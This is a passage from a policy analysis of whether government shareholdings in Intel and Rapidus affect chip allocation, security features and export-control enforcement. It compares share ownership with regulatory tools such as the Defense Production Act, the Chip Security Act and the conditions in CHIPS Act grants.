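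Intel's case doesn't isolate the effect of shareholding either. Commerce had a reason to follow the company's progress before August 2025, because it was paying Intel's grant, and it would have a reason now even without shares. The stake has probably made their contact closer and given both sides more to gain from it. The clearest sign that it affects who gets chips would be Intel repeatedly serving American buyers first when foreign buyers had offered better terms, but nobody outside the company has the order book to check.

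### Priority orders and proposals to serve US buyers first

The Defense Production Act gives the government a much more direct way to decide who gets chips than owning shares does. It lets the president require a company to accept certain orders for national defence and fill them before others. The Commerce Department runs this system for industrial goods. If obeying such an order makes a company fail to deliver to another customer, the Act protects it from damages, which removes the foundry's biggest problem in the example.

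The government would still have to connect the order to national defence. That would be fairly easy if the AI company needed the wafers for a Pentagon contract and much harder if it wanted them for a commercial chatbot. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. Congress must also renew these powers periodically. None of these conditions depends on who owns the factory, so the government could send the same order to Intel or to TSMC's plant in Arizona.

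The European Union has a narrower version in its Chips Act of 2023. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, can declare a supply crisis on the Commission's proposal. The Commission can then require certain factories to prioritize orders for critical sectors. This duty applies mainly to factories that have accepted a special status under the Act, so companies know about it in advance. A European AI company that merely wanted more processors would probably not qualify.

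The GAIN AI Act, the best-known US proposal to put domestic buyers first, would have required sellers of advanced AI chips to offer them to American customers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. Any version still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

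Commerce adopted part of the idea through export licences. Under a rule of January 2026, companies seeking to sell certain Nvidia-class AI chips to China had to show that American customers had enough supply and that the exports would not divert foundry capacity from them. The rule also capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold to American customers. It covered only those exports to China, so it would not have moved wafers away from a buyer in Europe or Japan. But it applied to Nvidia, which designs the chips and chooses its customers, and the government did not need to own Nvidia shares to impose it.

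## Whether shares could impose security features or compliance with AI chip controls

A government that owns part of a chipmaker might want the company to build security features into its chips, or to follow export controls more strictly. Neither the US shares in Intel nor Japan's shares in Rapidus give the government a right to demand security features. Shares also add little to export controls, which bind a company whoever owns it. The deal that gave the US government its Intel shares even removed several conditions on Chinese business that Intel had accepted in 2024.

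### How a chip can show where it is

Smugglers often buy AI chips through a company in a country where the sale is legal, then move them to China. Location verification is meant to expose the move. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within four milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of Singapore and can't be in China. A slow answer proves much less, since a congested network can delay the reply of a chip that hasn't moved.

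Intel's managers could order the feature for the processors Intel designs, and the company already has much of the technology. Some of its server processors can prove to a remote computer that they are genuine, and it has sold processors with functions that customers could unlock later by buying a licence.

But Intel designs few of the chips that worry export regulators most. In 2024 it missed a $500 million sales target for Gaudi, its AI accelerator, while Nvidia's data centre business brought in about $115 billion in the year to January 2025. Even if every Intel chip could report its location, nearly all the hardware that trains leading AI models would be unaffected.

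At Rapidus, the customer would have to put the security circuit in its layout and write the firmware that responds to the server. A larger shareholding would not change this. Mubadala can elect every director of GlobalFoundries, but those directors couldn't add a feature to a customer's design. They could only refuse to manufacture designs that lacked it.

### Asking Intel and Rapidus for the feature

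Suppose the Commerce Department wants every server processor and AI accelerator that Intel sells abroad to respond to location checks. Its shares give it no say over product design. If another stockholder proposed the feature and the board objected, the department's duty to vote with the board would stop it from supporting the proposal. Even if the proposal passed, it would not normally bind the board.

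The Commerce Department can do more as a regulator than as a shareholder. It can make export licences conditional on location checks, for Nvidia and AMD as well as Intel. The condition would not cover most of Intel's ordinary processors, which civilian buyers in most countries can import without an individual licence. The government can also specify security features as a customer, through the Secure Enclave programme, but only in the chips it buys.

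Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could ask Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to add a security feature to the company's chips. An optional feature that customers could switch off would cost Intel little, and Tan might well agree. A compulsory one would be much harder to accept because it could put at risk Intel's revenue from China, which was about $12.7 billion in 2025. AMD sells competing processors and would have no reason to copy the feature, so Tan would have to explain to the other stockholders why Intel had put itself at a disadvantage.

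A grant contract is a more direct way to impose security features. Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), the contract for its CHIPS Act grant, made the company adopt plans against counterfeit chips, including "requirements to integrate security features into production processes". The clause did not cover location, but Commerce could have negotiated a location requirement in the same way. Commerce and Intel removed the clause when they rewrote the contract in August 2025.

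Neither the Japanese state's 11.5% of the votes in Rapidus nor its veto over core-technology contracts would let it require a circuit in a customer's chip. METI could achieve more through its aid, because its selection rules already require cybersecurity measures for the chips. It could interpret those rules to require a key in every chip that leaves the Chitose factory, which Rapidus could add on its own. The location check would still depend on the customer's firmware, and a foreign designer that objected could take its next chip to another foundry.

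A government could draft a golden share that required a chip designer to get state consent before selling any new AI processor abroad. The state could then refuse consent until the company added a required security feature. But this would work much like an export licence that applied to only one company.

### The Chip Security Act

A law could require such features from every exporter at once. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Secretary one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with methods feasible at enactment.

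The term covers more than features inside chips, so Commerce could choose regular audits at the buyer's site, company statements or location signals. The Act could therefore take effect without any chip having to report its location. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so a smuggler could prepare for them. Commerce could presumably address this by requiring surprise visits in its rules.

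The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account. Foster has an interest in the bill, but his account is plausible because in December 2025 Nvidia itself described optional software that can show data centre operators where their chips are.

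The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law in 2026 is the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November the Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding, with the final text expected in December. If Congress leaves the Act out and doesn't pass it separately, it too will lapse in January 2027.

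A law would be commercially safer for Intel than a private request from its government stockholder, because AMD and Nvidia would face the same rule. Buyers could not avoid the rule by choosing another American supplier, though they could still choose a Chinese one.

### Foreign suspicion of state access

A buyer who thinks a chip gives the US government access may stop buying it, even if the suspicion is wrong. Chinese authorities and groups close to them accused three American chipmakers of security problems between 2023 and 2025.

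In May 2023, after a security review, China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the memory chipmaker Micron. Micron estimated that about half of its sales to China-based customers were at risk, or more than a tenth of its worldwide revenue.

In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group with government ties, accused Intel of selling processors with frequent security flaws and a built-in management system that could serve as a backdoor. It called for an official review of the products Intel sold in China. Intel said it would discuss the concerns with the authorities and defended its commitment to security.

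On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed to meet US export limits. The regulator cited calls by American politicians for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Nvidia said it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the three months to October, but it sold only about $50 million. The accusation probably contributed to the shortfall, though China was also encouraging its companies to buy domestic chips.

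The US government owned no shares in Intel when the association made its accusation, and it was not a major shareholder in Micron or Nvidia. So Chinese officials didn't need state ownership as a reason to suspect these companies. In Nvidia's case, they pointed to proposed features, so a law like the Chip Security Act could hurt American sales in China more than a shareholding would.

State ownership could still make the problem worse. Customers can see that Intel's share agreement gives the Commerce Department no access to chip designs, but also that Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan visits the department about once a month, which the agreement does not require. When Intel announced the stake, it warned of possible "adverse reactions" from customers, foreign governments and others.

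Sales figures can't yet show whether that happened. China's share of Intel's revenue fell from 29% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, but the US government held stock for only the last four months of 2025. Chinese competitors, trade disputes and Intel's shortages also affect the figure. If Intel added a tracking feature because the government had asked for one as a stockholder, customers would see the connection much more easily.

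### What shares could add to export controls

A company that breaks US export rules can face heavy fines and lose the right to export, and its managers can go to prison, whereas a stockholder cannot threaten comparable penalties.

Commerce also has better access to information as a regulator than as a shareholder. It can inspect a company's export records and demand documents, while its Intel shares carry no special information rights. A government director could see more than a shareholder can, but mainly information the company already had.

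In late 2026, Congress was investigating how Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China, including the company's sales to Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted after 11 hours of questioning that some chips had ended up in China, but said Nvidia hadn't known. A government-appointed director on Nvidia's board might have seen internal warnings, but not what a customer had hidden from the company. The Commerce Department may have known more than Nvidia did. A Republican senator has demanded the department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company.

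Shares could matter more for sales that export rules permit. A company can design a chip that falls just below an export threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20. A government stockholder could ask managers to stay further below the threshold, or to turn down a questionable buyer even when the sale is legal. At Intel, such a request would not be binding, and Commerce could instead tighten the rule for every company.

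A stockholder can also sue on a company's behalf if directors knowingly ignore signs that the company is breaking the law. Commerce could in principle bring such a case over export violations at Intel, but it would seldom have reason to, since it can penalise the company directly.

A veto over technology transfers would add more than any of this. Export controls apply to listed technologies, destinations and buyers, so Japan's veto over important contracts about Rapidus's core technology could stop a transfer they allow, such as a licence to a competitor in a friendly country. The US government has no such veto at Intel, though the 2024 grant contract restricted some of the same dealings.

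### The China conditions in Intel's grant

The CHIPS Act requires companies that accept its grants to limit their business in certain countries, chiefly China, but also Russia, Iran and North Korea. Intel's contract sets out the limits in detail.

For ten years from November 2024, Intel and its affiliates may not make significant investments that expand chipmaking in those countries. New factories count as expansions, as do new production lines that raise an existing factory's capacity by more than 5%. The contract makes exceptions for older chips (for logic chips, generally the 28-nanometre generation or earlier). Intel could build a new factory for these chips in China if at least 85% of the factory's output, by value, went into products used there.

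If Intel breaks this rule, the government recovers the whole grant unless the Commerce Secretary waives repayment. Intel must also notify Commerce of any planned deal that might expand capacity in China, even if it believes an exception applies. The 2025 amendment kept this duty, so Commerce still gets some advance information about Intel's plans in its role as grantor rather than stockholder.

The contract also restricted joint research and technology licensing with "foreign entities of concern" when the technology raised national security concerns. These entities include companies on Commerce's Entity List, an export blacklist, and Chinese companies in which the Chinese government holds at least a quarter of the votes. The restriction did not stop Intel from giving a foundry customer the information needed to design chips for Intel's factories.

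The amendment says that these limits "shall remain in full force and effect", but it seems to have ended the research and licensing ban by changing the definition of a completed project. The ban lasts only until each project counts as complete, and the spending that Intel certified in August 2025 was enough for all of them to qualify under the new definition. The amendment also made the total easier to reach by counting spending from February 2023, almost a year earlier than before.

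On a literal reading, the ban had therefore expired by the time Commerce received its shares. Commerce could argue that nobody would expressly keep a ban that had already ended, and a court might accept that. Export rules would still require a licence for many of the same transfers.

| Condition in the 2024 contract | Position after August 2025 |
|---|---|
| No significant expansion of chipmaking in China, with exceptions for older chips | In force until November 2034 |
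| No joint research or licensing of sensitive technology with foreign entities of concern | Still in the text, but apparently expired |
| Intel must not itself become a foreign entity of concern | Still in the text, but apparently expired |
| No complete chipmaking machines from foreign entities of concern in the funded projects | Removed |
| Checks on suppliers' ownership, and plans against cyberattacks and insider threats | Removed |
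| Commerce's right to audit and inspect the projects | Removed |

The old contract also required Intel, when it requested a payment, to confirm that it had obeyed export control laws for the past five years, apart from minor unintentional errors. The amendment dropped this requirement for the final $5.695 billion. Intel still had to obey the law, but Commerce could no longer withhold a payment for lack of this confirmation.

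Commerce thus gave up several contractual powers over Intel's dealings with China, and the shares it received do not replace them. It may have thought export rules were enough, or that Intel needed the money too urgently for further conditions.

### The tools from ACM Research

The ban on Chinese machines soon took on practical importance. In December 2025 Reuters, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that Intel had tested chipmaking tools from ACM Research that year (story carried by Taipei Times, 2025). ACM is a Californian company with deep roots in China. The US government had put its units in Shanghai and South Korea on the Entity List in December 2024, alleging that they had helped China's military or its chip industry. ACM denied this.

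Intel reportedly tested two of ACM's "wet etch" tools, which use liquid chemicals to remove material from wafers, for possible use in its most advanced process. Reuters couldn't establish whether Intel had decided to adopt them and had no evidence that Intel had broken US rules, according to The Standard's *Intel has tested chipmaking tools from firm with sanctioned China unit*. ACM would not discuss particular customers, but said it had sold tools from its Asian operations to American customers and that a "major US-based semiconductor manufacturer" was testing three of its tools. ACM's statement makes the report more credible but does not identify Intel as that manufacturer.

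The tests could be lawful because the Entity List restricts what companies send to a listed firm, not what they buy from it. However, Intel might need a licence if ACM's Asian engineers learned controlled details of Intel's process while installing or repairing a machine.

The 2024 grant contract went further than the export rules. Its ban covered complete etching machines and applied to research as well as production. If ACM's Shanghai unit had built a tool, Intel could have breached the contract by using it at the funded factories in Oregon, where Intel develops new processes. Intel would then have had 45 days to fix the breach. The public version of the contract has a redaction after this clause, which may conceal exceptions. Reuters dated the tests only to 2025, so they could have taken place before or after the ban ended on 27 August.

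In March 2026, six senators from both parties wrote to Tan about the tests (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They asked whether Intel had sought guidance from Commerce's export control bureau, what protects its manufacturing secrets, and what it had done, "given the federal government's financial stake", to keep taxpayers' investment from helping foreign adversaries. One of the senators, Tom Cotton, had questioned Tan's Chinese investments before the share deal. Walden International, the investment firm Tan founded, invested in ACM in 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel tests chipmaking tools from sanctioned China-focused tool maker, report claims*.

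The senators treated public ownership as a reason for Intel to be more careful. That argument may influence a company that wants to stay on good terms with Washington, but the shares gave Commerce no power to stop the tests. Members of both parties have proposed the Chip EQUIP Act, which would bar companies from installing Chinese tools in factories that receive CHIPS Act money and so restore by law much of what Intel's contract no longer requires.

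### A government that earns money from chip sales

Ownership could also weaken export controls. If a government earns more when a chipmaker sells more, it has a reason to approve doubtful sales or overlook violations. The clearest American example involves the government taking a share of sales revenue rather than owning stock.

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of two AI chips in China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in exchange for export licences. President Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation implementing the payment.

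The administration changed the arrangement within months. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% import tariff on a narrow group of AI chips, including the H200. These chips are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, so the government can tax them on arrival. That avoids some of the legal objections to an export tax, but the government still earns money only if it approves the sale.

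If Commerce licensed 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each, the government would collect $750 million that it wouldn't get by refusing. That is a large sum for one decision, but only about 0.014% of the federal government's annual revenue of roughly $5.2 trillion. Supporters of such deals can reasonably argue that no president would knowingly accept a serious military risk for so little money. The Defence, State and Energy departments also review licence applications, and they don't collect the tariff.

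The Intel stake creates a similar but less direct interest. At a share price of $55, a new export limit that reduced Intel's value by 5% would cost the government about $780 million on paper. By contrast, if Commerce fined Intel $100 million, the government would collect the full amount and bear about $5.6 million of the cost as a stockholder.

Shares would also give a government more reason to ignore smuggling than a tariff on licensed sales does, at least until the company is caught. A shareholder gains from any profitable sale, wherever the chip ends up. A government that collects a tariff earns nothing when smugglers move chips from Singapore to China, and may lose money if Chinese buyers then need fewer legal chips.

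The government's financial interest in Intel may affect export decisions less than officials' desire to see the company succeed. Lutnick's department holds the Intel shares, helps the company find customers and decides on its export licences. The president has publicly celebrated gains in the shares, so a fall after a new export rule would be embarrassing even if it had little effect on the budget. An official who has spent a year helping Intel succeed may also find its case for a licence more convincing than an unfamiliar company's.

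Japan has a similar conflict. METI oversees the state's shares in Rapidus and also administers Japan's export controls. Rapidus has no volume sales yet, so the two roles have had little chance to clash.

### Evidence on enforcement

No public evidence shows that the Intel stake has changed how Commerce enforces its rules. Such a change would be hard to detect because US law keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders can't compare Intel's treatment with AMD's. In May 2024, before it owned any Intel shares, Commerce revoked licences that had let Intel sell processors to the Chinese technology company Huawei. If Commerce now let Intel make a comparable sale but refused AMD, that would be much stronger evidence of favouritism than if it relaxed the rules for everyone.

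Commerce has continued to tighten some controls since it became a stockholder. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule could reduce demand for American AI chips, but it is weak evidence of how Commerce would treat Intel, because Intel sells few of the chips concerned.

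The dispute over Nvidia shows that members of Congress can suspect weak enforcement even when the state holds no shares in the chipmaker. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked at a hearing on 3 December why "our government" had let Huang put national security at risk. *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, asked whether the Commerce Secretary had authorised sales of sensitive chips to China. Revenue from licensed sales could be one motive for leniency, but it can't easily explain a failure to stop smuggling, which earned the government no such revenue.

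Taiwan's experience also suggests that owning shares in a chipmaker does not necessarily make a government lenient toward it. Taiwan's government restricted TSMC's factories in China while holding shares in the company, even though the limits could reduce TSMC's profits and therefore the value of its stake. Taiwan had strong security reasons to risk that loss, and another government might choose differently.

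One way to reduce the conflict is to have one agency hold the shares and another enforce the rules. Commerce both holds the Intel shares and issues the export licences. Congress has begun to consider controls on state shareholding, but for the Pentagon rather than Commerce. In June 2026 a Senate panel proposed an oversight board, briefings for Congress and limits on the Pentagon's direct investments in companies, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).
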